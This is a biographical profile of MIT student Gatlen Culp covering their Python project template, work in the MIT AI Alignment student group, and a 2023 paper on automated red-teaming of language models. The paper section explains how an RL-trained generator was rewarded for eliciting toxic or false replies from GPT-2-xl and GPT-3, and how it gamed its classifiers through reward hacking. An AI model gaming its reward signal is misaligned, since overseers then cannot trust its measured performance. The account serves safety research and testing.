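# Gatlen Culp: MIT student, alignment organizer and co-author of a red-teaming paper

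## Who is Gatlen Culp, and what did they study and build?

Gatlen Culp studied computer science at MIT and took part in AI safety research and organizing as a student. Their short public record consists of one research paper from 2023, a seat on the board of a student group, and some open-source software. Most of the information about Culp's education and interests comes from web pages Culp wrote.

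A language model is a program that developers train on text so that it can continue or answer the text a user gives it. AI alignment means making AI systems act in line with the goals and values of their users and of society. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, which includes alignment, security and policy. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail, so that its developers can fix the failures.

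Culp co-wrote *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a way to red-team a language model when the testers do not yet have an automatic way to recognize a bad answer. Culp is the fourth of its five authors. In *Building Safe AI*, an undated podcast episode, host Nabil Laoudji introduces Culp as a board member of MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group that began in 2022. Its organizers describe it as a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI".

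### Education and stated interests

Culp was a senior at MIT when they wrote a résumé page that dates from January 2026 or earlier. On it, they list a bachelor's degree in computer science with a concentration in AI and decision making, a minor in economics, and a graduation year of 2026. Their relevant courses include machine learning, algorithms, statistics and inference, microeconomics, macroeconomics, and multivariable calculus. It is unconfirmed whether they completed the degree or what work they did afterwards.

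Culp posted a short profile on GitHub on 14 January 2025, as a junior. Apart from the class year, its description of Culp matches the one on the later résumé word for word. It lists a background in "software engineering and entrepreneurship/organization" and an interest in AI safety "from a technical, policy, and cybersecurity perspective". Culp's interests may have stayed the same over that year, or Culp may have just reused the old text.

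Those perspectives correspond to fairly different jobs. Technical researchers study how AI systems behave and how to change that behavior. Policy people work on the laws and rules that companies and governments follow, while cybersecurity specialists try to stop attackers from stealing a model or using it to cause harm. The 2023 paper is technical work, but it is somewhat related to security, since red-teaming is named after exercises in which one team plays the attacker.

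In *Resources for AIS University Groups*, a list for organizers of student AI safety groups, Culp gives their titles at MAIA as Operations Director and Compute Director. The list has an update from 10 March 2024, in the middle of Culp's time at MIT.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | The red-teaming paper appears, with MIT as Culp's affiliation | Casper and colleagues |
| March 2024 | Culp is Operations Director and Compute Director of MAIA | Culp, resource list |
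| January 2025 | Culp is a junior at MIT | Culp, GitHub profile |
| January 2026 or earlier | Culp is a senior, due to graduate in 2026 | Culp, résumé page |

Culp's class year suggests that they were finishing their first year at MIT when the paper came out in June 2023. A bachelor's degree there normally takes four years, so a 2026 graduate would usually have started in autumn 2022. The junior and senior labels fit this timeline, but Culp could have started earlier and taken time off.

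### Gatlen's Opinionated Template

Culp's main documented software is Gatlen's Opinionated Template (GOTem), a template for starting new projects in the programming language Python. Culp distributes it through the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of installable Python code, and its page there describes it as a project builder "for power users and researchers". GOTem has no special connection to AI safety, and it is mostly evidence for the software-engineering background that Culp claims.

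A project template is a folder of ready-made files with blanks in them. It spares a programmer chores such as making folders, choosing libraries and setting up tests. The user answers some questions about the new project, and a program copies the files and fills in the blanks with the answers. In GOTem, that program builds on Cookiecutter, a general tool for creating projects from templates. Cookiecutter marks each blank with a name in double curly brackets. For example, the placeholder for the project's code folder might become "my_analysis" in the finished copy.

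GOTem is a fork, or separately maintained copy, of DrivenData's *Cookiecutter Data Science* (CCDS), a widely used template for data analysis, so Culp did not design the whole layout. Culp tries to keep the fork up to date with the original so that GOTem's users also get DrivenData's later improvements.

The most important thing GOTem takes from CCDS is its separation of data from code. The data folder has four parts: raw data, which nobody is supposed to edit; data from third parties; half-transformed data; and the final datasets that a model will use. Separate scripts download or generate the data, compute the features (the quantities a model takes as input), train the model, run it, and draw the plots. If the raw data never changes and every later step is in a script, a second researcher can in principle rerun the scripts and get the same results. GOTem keeps these folders and scripts under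 the same names.

GOTem leaves fewer choices to the user than CCDS does. In the sample session that DrivenData publishes, a CCDS user picks from seven options for managing a project's libraries, five formats for listing them and three options for testing, and also chooses a license, a place to store data and other settings. GOTem is what programmers call "opinionated", meaning that Culp has made many of these choices in advance. On PyPI, Culp compares CCDS to "white bread", ready for toppings, and GOTem to the "everything burger".

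### What a user gets

To start a project, the user installs the package, goes to the folder that will hold the project and types the command "gotem", which creates a project folder there. According to the documentation site, *Gatlen's Opinionated Template (GOTem)*, the command uses Culp's template by default but also accepts a different one. The contents of the new folder depend on the user's settings.

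Culp keeps the data folders and scripts from CCDS but puts everything the code produces (computed features, trained models, reports and figures) in a single folder. CCDS keeps models and reports in separate top-level folders. Culp marks the combined folder with a picture of a wastebasket, presumably because a user can delete its contents and generate them again.

A "secrets" folder is probably the most useful addition for someone doing research with online AI services. These services identify a paying user by a key, a string of characters that works like a password and is easy to publish by accident along with the code. GOTem sets up the folder so that Git, the program that records and shares versions of the code, ignores the keys inside. Example files beside them show a collaborator which keys the project needs without revealing them. The folder can also hold the keys for logging in to remote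 computers, so the user doesn't have to add a new one to their personal settings for every project.

Other additions help the same code run on different machines. The template includes configuration for Docker, a tool that packages a program with the system software it needs, and for a "dev container", which gives each programmer on a project the same working environment. Once the code is on GitHub, automatic checks test it on several operating systems, and another job updates the documentation when the user releases a new version. The template also includes forms for reporting problems and proposing changes, which a researcher working alone may never need but which help once other people join.

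Culp also supplies settings for two code editors, Visual Studio Code and Cursor. The Cursor settings include a file of instructions for the language model that helps write code. Two other files contain short commands for routine jobs such as testing, formatting and publishing. Culp advertises extra starter files for students' assignments in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and the sciences.

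Culp's taste shows most in the choice of libraries. Among the built-in choices, uv installs a project's libraries, and Ruff checks the code for mistakes and tidies its formatting. Polars handles tables of data, and Pydantic checks that data has the expected form. Typer helps build command-line programs, FastAPI helps build web services, and Loguru logs what a program did. Culp sums up the preference as "Modern Over Ubiquitous" and concedes that newer tools may have thinner documentation. A collaborator who knows only Pandas, the older and more common library for tables, would also have to learn Polars or replace it.

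### How finished it is

Culp has not presented the GOTem template as a finished product in any version on record. On PyPI, Culp warned that version 0.0.5 was "Not yet ready for production!" By version 0.6.1, Culp had added that the template "may fail to work between versions". The source download grew from 20.6 to 30.2 kilobytes between the two versions, while the feature list and folder layout stayed practically the same.

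Some users of the later version found that the template incorrectly set up Git LFS, an add-on to Git for large files. Culp was working on a fix and meanwhile suggested copying GOTem's code by hand, telling Git LFS not to fetch the large files, and installing from that copy. The users' reports show that people other than Culp had tried the template, but not how many.

Culp maintains GOTem alone, so they warn in the documentation that they may neglect features they seldom use and may do less testing on setups unlike their own. Anyone who wants different defaults can make their own fork. The documentation's inactive instructions for Conda, another installation tool, still name the CCDS package instead of Culp's.

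In the PyPI description, Culp wonders whether some of the added features should have gone into DrivenData's CCDS in the first place, and asks contributors with major changes to consider offering them there. Culp also says CCDS is probably better for people who want a minimal setup, a large user base or a predictable release schedule.

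## What did the 2023 red-teaming paper do, and what did it find?

In 2023, automated red-teaming usually started with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Testers trained one language model to write prompts for another, and rewarded the first each time the classifier flagged the second's reply. *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, which Culp wrote that year with Casper and other colleagues, argues that testers often have no suitable classifier because it is hard to predict how a new model will fail. It also argues that testers who do have one gain little from the attack, since the developer could use the same classifier to clean the training data or block bad replies.

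The point about blocking replies is open to dispute. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) argue that blocking is usually impractical because the model may have to write several replies before one passes the filter, which takes computing time, and perhaps none will pass. They would rather find the bad prompts before release and retrain the model. Even on their view, the lack of a classifier is still a problem. In the 2023 method, the testers start with a rough idea of what counts as bad output and build the classifier themselves.

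The paper tested this on GPT-2-xl and GPT-3 text-davinci-002, two OpenAI models that are now obsolete, so the failure rates below don't apply to current systems.

### Authors and funding

The first version of the paper appeared on 15 June 2023 and the third on 11 October, according to its submission record. Culp's co-authors were Stephen Casper, Jason Lin, Joe Kwon and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The title page lists CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, for Casper and Hadfield-Menell, Stanford for Lin, and just MIT for Kwon and Culp.

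The Stanford Existential Risk Initiative partly supported Lin, Kwon and Culp. The Future of Life Institute supported Casper, and the Open Philanthropy Project helped pay for computing and data collection. The main text and appendices don't list each author's contributions, so no part of the work can be credited to Culp alone.

Hadfield-Menell is an associate professor at MIT and runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group there. The group studies the internals of AI systems, how systems can learn reliably from human feedback, and how society could oversee them. The people who labeled data for the 2023 paper saw a survey under the group's name. The group's website lists the paper as a preprint and the dataset as a resource, both with Culp's name, but these listings don't show that Culp belonged to the group. Casper has since become an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to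 Harvard's *Stephen Casper* page, and works on AI safeguards, incidents and governance.

### How the method works

In the Explore step, the researchers collected 80,000 sentences of a model's output and selected a varied 20,000. They turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar sentences, and grouped the embeddings with K-means. This procedure places a fixed number of center points, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its sentences, and repeats until the groups stop changing. For GPT-2-xl, the researchers made 100 groups and drew 200 sentences at random from each. A group of 3,000 near-identical sentences would therefore contribute as many sentences as a group of 250 unusual ones, which gives rare kinds of output a better chance of reaching the testers.

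In the Establish step, people read the sample, choose categories that fit it and label each sentence. The researchers then trained five classifiers on the labels and used them together. They wanted people to choose the categories after seeing the output because, they argued, human preferences form gradually and depend on context.

The Exploit step used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2-large to write prompts. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt and shifts toward whatever scored well. Here the reward combined the classifiers' confidence that the target's reply was harmful with the average cosine distance between the prompts in a batch. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two prompts' embeddings, so it is 0 for identical prompts and grows as prompts become less alike.

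A made-up example shows why the reward included variety as well as harm. Suppose the generator has found one question about vaccines that scores 0.9 for harm, and ten questions on different subjects that score 0.6 each. If only harm counts, the best policy is to ask the vaccine question every time, and the testers learn about one flaw. Now add the average distance between prompts to the score. Ten copies of the vaccine question are 0 apart and still score 0.9, while ten different questions that lie 0.5 apart on average score 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the generator does better by asking all ten.

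Researchers call this repetition mode collapse. It can also happen before the generator has found a useful prompt, because a model that keeps writing the same prompt never produces the ones that would work.

### Toxic text from GPT-2-xl

In the first experiment, the researchers used an existing toxicity classifier instead of human labelers. This gave up the "from scratch" premise but made the result easy to measure. The classifier marked less than 1% of the explored sentences as toxic, so the researchers added paraphrases of those sentences to balance the data. They then trained five classifiers of their own, which recognized 76% of toxic sentences and over 99% of harmless ones in data kept out of training.

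After training, the generator's prompts drew toxic replies 31% of the time, averaged over two runs. The generator had never received rewards directly from the stand-in, which did the final scoring, so the attack had found more than quirks of the five classifiers. But the check was not fully independent, because the classifiers had learned from the stand-in's labels.

Without the variety reward, the rate fell to 0%, and the generator produced prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you".

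### False statements from GPT-3

GPT-3 seldom made checkable claims unless prompted to, so the team used openings such as "A weird fact:" and filtered out the text that looked least like a factual statement. They limited their target to falsehoods that a typical adult would recognize, rather than every factual error.

Contractors from Surge AI who had passed a six-question test labeled the resulting 20,000 statements. Two people judged each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. "Neither" covered opinions, vague or ungrammatical sentences, and facts that few people know. A statement counted as true if at least one person chose "true" and neither chose "false", and the reverse rule applied to "false". Under these rules, 60% of the statements were labeled true, 22% false and 18% neither. The released dataset of statements and labels is called CommonClaim.

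The labels record what people believe, which sometimes differs from the facts. The claim that camels store water in their humps was labeled "true" because the misconception is common. The correct claim that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived was labeled "neither".

For comparison, Culp and his co-authors trained a second set of classifiers on labels from ChatGPT, which agreed with the human labels on only 54% of the statements. They trained a third set on *CREAK*, a collection of about 13,000 true or false claims that crowdworkers wrote about particular people, places and things. They ran the attack twice with each set.

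| Labels behind the classifiers | Explored text flagged as false | Replies to attack prompts flagged as false | The authors' reading of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (CommonClaim) | 30% | 74% | Related to political misinformation |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 76% | No apparent tendency to be false |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | No apparent tendency to be false |

The CREAK attack scored highest but failed at its purpose. Its prompts and replies were mostly toxic text about violent events, with no real claim. The ChatGPT attack ended in toxic text or nonsense that resembled computer code. In both cases the generator found text that its classifiers wrongly flagged as false, which researchers call reward hacking.

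Casper and colleagues partly credit the "neither" label for the better CommonClaim result. A classifier with only "true" and "false" labels has to assign every fragment, insult and opinion to one of them, and the generator is rewarded whenever such text is classified as "false". A third label gives the classifier another option for that text. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the ChatGPT labels also included "neither". The generator fooled the classifiers trained on those labels even though they recognized 58% of "neither" statements in validation, compared with 19% for the classifiers trained on human labels. Casper and colleagues conclude that human labels were key too. They did not run the attack using human labels with "neither" removed, which would have shown how much that category contributed.

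### How much the 74% proves

The 74% comes from the same classifiers that the generator was trained to satisfy. In validation, they correctly identified 90% of common-knowledge truths but only 44% of common-knowledge falsehoods. They labeled 30% of the explored statements false, while people labeled 22% false. If the 44% rate held for the whole set, people agreed with only about a third of the classifiers' "false" labels. The actual agreement was probably higher, because the set includes the sentences used to train the classifiers.

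The authors reply that accuracy "is not important" here and that the classifiers only have to provide a suitable reward signal. That is a fair defense of the training method, since a generator can learn from a crude score as long as false replies tend to score higher. It is a weaker defense of the 74% as a measurement, because the control runs scored 95% and 76% with no visible falsehoods. Having people label a random sample of the final replies would have been a better test, but the authors report no such check.

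The remaining evidence is the authors' own reading of the replies and the samples they printed. The prompts were mostly about Republicans, Democrats, Russia and Barack Obama. Almost none of the statements that people had labeled false were about these subjects, so the authors infer that the classifiers had generalized and learned that GPT-3's political claims were often false. Some samples fit this explanation, such as a reply that refers to a "President Donald Trudeau". Others break down into word fragments that are hard to call true or false, so the classifiers may partly have been reacting to garbled text unlike anything they had trained on.

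An earlier version of the paper described GPT-3's replies as "dishonest". The October abstract uses "false" instead, which suits the evidence better because the experiment doesn't show whether a model has information that contradicts what it writes.

The variety reward mattered in this experiment too. Without it, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. Even with it, the researchers saw some mode collapse, and they list generating varied, fluent attack prompts as an open problem. They also acknowledge that starting from scratch takes more exploration and manual screening. They had not tested the method in cases where testers have no idea in advance what kind of failure to look for, because in both experiments they knew they were looking for toxicity or falsehood.

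### Later work on varied attacks

In tests by Hong and colleagues, the 2023 approach produced less varied prompts than their own. Their method rewards a prompt for differing from everything the generator has written so far in training. The 2023 reward compares prompts only within a batch, so a generator could in principle satisfy it by repeating the same mixed batch. The comparison may not be quite fair, however, because Hong and colleagues describe the 2023 reward as one for varied replies from the target, whereas Casper and colleagues say they measured the prompts.

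The problem persists in newer models. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender and rewarded it only for success. After 24 updates in each of three runs, the attacker kept only 61% to 63% of its original variety, again measured by cosine distance, while its success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In 2023, collapse had ruined the GPT-2-xl attack, but this attacker kept improving as its variety fell, so testers who tracked only the success rate would have missed the change.

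A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), points to the success-only reward as the source of the narrowing. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures, so training kept pulling the attacker toward similar attacks. The narrowing happened even when the defender never changed, and it happened sooner. At the halfway point, the attacker facing a fixed defender had 50% of its variety left, compared with 89% for one whose defender was also learning. Tava ran each condition only once, so those two figures are rough.

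*PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers rewarded simply for variety can earn the reward by rewording a few strategies, and proposes rewarding them for covering new strategies instead. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a penalty for similar attacks slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of attack and raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some other settings, the same penalty made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

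An attacker trained to maximize reward can do so by repeating its single best prompt, so some researchers have changed the training goal. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains the attacker to produce each prompt in proportion to its reward. If only two prompts existed, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, it would write them 60% and 40% of the time. *Active Attacks* (2026) reports that methods of this kind still often get stuck. It instead regularly retrains the target to resist the attacks found so far, so the old prompts no longer earn rewards. In a direct comparison, its attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the earlier method, and it used 6% more computation.

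This matters for defense because developers train models on the attacks. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* that protecting a model against many kinds of attack requires finding many kinds first. The 2023 paper was right about the need for variety, but a single reward for cosine distance now looks like an early and rather weak way to get it.

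### What became of CommonClaim

Researchers have used CommonClaim for longer than the attack, mostly to study how language models handle truth. Casper and colleagues hoped the "neither" statements would be useful in this research, since earlier studies left such statements out, but later researchers have largely dropped them again. As *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) explains, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark kept only statements labeled true or false and removed the surplus true ones, so that guessing would score 50%. *Latent Debate* (2025) likewise uses 500 statements, balanced between true and false, to study how models reach a yes-or-no decision.

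*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used the balanced version of 4,450 statements as a messier test than the usual template sentences. When asked for honest or plain answers, most models scored between 73% and 79% on CommonClaim, compared with 94% or more on simple template sentences. Some of that gap may come from errors in the labels, since a model that correctly rejects the claim about camels' humps is marked wrong.

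Another difficulty is that the wording of the statements partly predicts their labels. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and take a high score as a sign that the model represents whether a statement is true. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained simple classifiers on the words and letter sequences alone, without a language model, and they correctly predicted 62% of the labels in the balanced version of CommonClaim. If a probe scores 75% on those statements, the fair baseline is therefore 62%, not the 50% that guessing would give.

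## What did Culp do at MIT AI Alignment, and what have they said in public?

Apart from the 2023 paper, Culp's best-documented work in AI safety is organizing at MAIA. They were its Operations Director and Compute Director around March 2024 and on its board when Nabil Laoudji interviewed them for a podcast, probably in late 2025. People have written far more about MAIA than about Culp's work there, and the published assessments of the group don't mention Culp.

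### How MAIA started

MAIA grew out of a weekly reading group in 2022, where about 15 students from Harvard and MIT read papers on AI alignment. That autumn the organizers expanded it into two groups, MAIA and the Harvard AI Safety Team, according to their late 2022 post *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. More than 230 people applied to the introductory course, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote the post.

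The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that the Harvard team had 35 members from the two universities. One of them was Stephen Casper, then an MIT graduate student, whose paper with Culp came out three months later. Culp may have met Casper through the student groups, but there is no evidence that this happened or that Culp had joined either group by then.

Both groups have the same parent organization, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). MAIA gets its funding from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In October 2024 the grantmaker recommended $1,170,000 for the two groups' operating costs, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024). The grantmaker also recommended $387,741 for CBAI's outreach and teaching, including support for the student groups. The announcements don't give MAIA's share of either grant.

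MAIA's faculty advisor is Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who worked with Samuel Marks on the balanced version of CommonClaim. Marks had organized the student groups' introductory course in 2022.

### How a student moves through the group

Most people come to MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) through AI Safety Fundamentals, an eight-week reading group that requires no background in AI. According to MAIA's *Get Involved* page, about 10 students meet weekly with two facilitators over dinner in MAIA's office during the fall and spring. They do all the reading at the meetings. In summer the course moves online, with about six students in each section.

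The summer version in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) starts with a self-paced introduction to machine learning, followed by trends in AI capability and then two ways training can go wrong. In an outer alignment failure, the developers reward something other than what they want, as happened with the CREAK attack in Culp's paper. In an inner alignment failure, the reward may be fine, but the model learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training.

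Later topics include how AI could cause a catastrophe, how to monitor a model that may be untrustworthy, and how to study a model's internal workings. The last two topics are law and policy (including US export controls on China) and careers in the field.

Students who finish the course and people with equivalent experience can apply for membership. Applicants must live in the Boston area but don't have to attend MIT. The application takes about an hour, and the executive board reviews each one. If the board worked the same way in Culp's time, reviewing applications was probably part of their job.

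Members can use the office at any hour, get free computing power for research, and meet weekly to discuss new work. MAIA also runs machine learning bootcamps with CBAI between semesters. Students need only Python and introductory linear algebra to take part, and the bootcamps are meant to teach them enough to reproduce published papers. Every semester, MAIA and its Harvard counterpart, now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), hold a weekend retreat for students and professionals. Some former members now work at AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and others in government or at research nonprofits.

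In 2026, MIT AI Alignment reported more than 300 active members, more than 1,300 people in its online chat, and 43 papers by members and alumni. MIT's student-group site lists 127 members. The difference may come from members who don't attend MIT, or the university's list may be out of date. The paper count includes alumni, so it doesn't measure research done at the club.

### What the early organizers thought of it

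In a post from late 2022, the organizers assessed the Harvard and MIT groups' first semester as large organizations. They thought their recruiting had worked because they presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and only secondarily as a way to do good. They also recruited through friends and advanced classes. All but one of the reading-group leaders had done research on the topic they taught, which the organizers believed made the discussions better and the groups more credible.

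They were also happy with having students read during meetings. To make time for it, they extended an existing course from seven weeks of 90-minute meetings to ten weeks of two-hour meetings. Students understood the material better when they weren't rushing to finish it beforehand, and the longer meetings didn't seem to tire them out.

MAIA did worse than the Harvard group at keeping people. The organizers weren't sure why, but they guessed that MAIA had started too late in the semester, that fewer groups of friends had joined together, and that MIT students might dislike reading groups. Another possible reason was that MAIA had no office, so its meetings moved between classrooms, while the Harvard students had a place to work and socialize. After one semester, the organizers couldn't tell which of these explanations were right.

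They also regretted putting so much effort into beginners. MAIA didn't run advanced meetings for its committed members until late in the term. Many students in the introductory course liked the recent research on the internal workings of models best, but the course didn't cover it until weeks seven and eight, after many people had dropped out.

The 2022 research program paired 20 students with mentors. In a reply below the post, one organizer guessed that almost none of the students had done research before, and that most of the value lay in learning how to do it. The organizer had told students that some of the projects probably wouldn't help with alignment at all.

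MAIA has since fixed some of these problems. It has an office, and its members hold regular research discussions. The introductory course is shorter, but it still covers models' internals fairly late, as the sixth of eight topics after the self-paced introduction.

### A visitor at the 2026 retreat

In late March 2026, a Carnegie Mellon University student attended the MAIA and AISST retreat and wrote about it in *Are we cooked?*. The student arrived believing companies exaggerated the race with China to escape regulation. They also thought students should build solid foundations instead of dropping out because the world might end in five years.

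Most of the speakers came from AI companies and nonprofits, and only one talk on the second day came from academia. Ross Nordby of Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a billion people under different kinds of regulation. Several other speakers suggested that AI might automate their own research within two or three years, and argued that people should therefore work on controlling it now.

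The student left thinking there were "real reasons" to expect this, and became more open to working at an AI company. They still planned to go to graduate school. They also still wanted much stronger regulation, and were surprised that many of the researchers who expected superintelligence soon agreed, though some seemed to think it was unrealistic.

Culp also thought AI safety was too hidden from the rest of the world, and that the focus on extinction from superintelligence drew attention away from slower dangers posed by less powerful systems.

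In 2022, the organizers had called their retreats unusually effective because several participants said they had become much more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. The Carnegie Mellon student's account makes that effect believable. On the second day, the student talked and thought about AI from 10 in the morning until 5 the next morning, and felt "alone" for days afterwards. But the career plans people report right after such a weekend may not predict what they do a year later.

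### Culp's time on the board

Culp's work at MAIA has only two known dates, about a year and a half apart. In March 2024, Culp updated the resource list that gives their titles. The podcast listing, which was online by January 2026, lists Culp as a board member. It links to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025, so the episode probably came out between September and January. Culp may not have served continuously, and there is no known record of when they joined or left.

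There is also no known description of Culp's duties. In 2022, the groups' operations work included booking rooms, printing readings, providing food and making sure facilitators arrived on time. An Operations Director in 2024 may have done much the same. The title of Compute Director suggests Culp managed the computing power that members use for research. No known source connects Culp to a particular course, retreat or bootcamp.

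By June 2026, MAIA's website listed seven people on the executive board and nine other organizers. Neither Culp nor the other podcast guest, Riya Tyagi, was among them. Culp expected to graduate that year, so they may have left when they finished their degree.

### The podcast

The episode with Laoudji runs for more than an hour and covers a wide range of subjects. The chapter titles group roughly as follows:

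| Subject | Time in the episode |
|---|---|
| What MAIA is, and why AI safety | 1:48–9:26 |
| Trends in interest in AI safety | 9:26–12:46 |
| Safety techniques and how models work | 12:46–29:00 |
| Private funding for safety research, and mentorship at AI companies | 29:00–34:14 |
| Policy, competition with China, threats from AI, and diplomacy | 34:14–43:13 |
| Demonstrations of dangerous capabilities | 43:13–46:54 |
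| Unemployment, and what different generations think of AI | 46:54–57:44 |
| How to get involved, and how to support MAIA | 57:44 to the end |

The longest of these parts is technical. It includes a chapter on mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behavior by finding the internal components that produce it. Another chapter covers situational awareness, or how much a model can detect about its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.

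The diplomacy chapter is about "Track II" talks, in which scientists and other private citizens from rival countries meet without officially representing their governments. The chapter on dangerous capabilities also covers *Slaughterbots*, a short film from the Future of Life Institute about small drones that hunt and kill people. Chapters near the end cover non-technical ways to help and the importance of communicators and artists.

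The listing gives only the subjects, so it doesn't show which guest held which view. The interpretability discussion could easily have come mostly from Tyagi, whose projects include tools for analyzing models' written reasoning and a comparison of kinds of probe. Culp had co-written a paper on red-teaming, but that isn't evidence of their views on interpretability, China or unemployment.

### Culp's reasons and other writing

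Culp's reasons for entering AI safety aren't on record in writing. The best place to listen for them is probably the chapter called "Why AI Safety?", which starts at 2:47 and lasts almost seven minutes.

MAIA's stated mission is weak evidence of Culp's own views on AI risk. According to MIT's student-group site, MIT AI Alignment aims to raise awareness of "potentially-existential risks" from advanced AI, but Culp may have joined for reasons other than worry about extinction. The early organizers deliberately recruited people who found the technical problems interesting. In a reply to their 2022 post, an organizer of a similar group at the University of Southern California wrote that "a good chunk" of that group's members weren't convinced that AI posed an existential risk this century. Culp's board seat suggests that they thought AI safety was worth a lot of their time, but it doesn't show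 how likely they think a catastrophe is.

General web searches for Culp's name turn up no posts on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, where people in the field often publish informal arguments. Culp may have posted there under a pseudonym, as many users do. Apart from the 2023 paper, Culp's known writing on AI safety consists of the resource list for student organizers and a one-sentence statement of interests on their résumé page.
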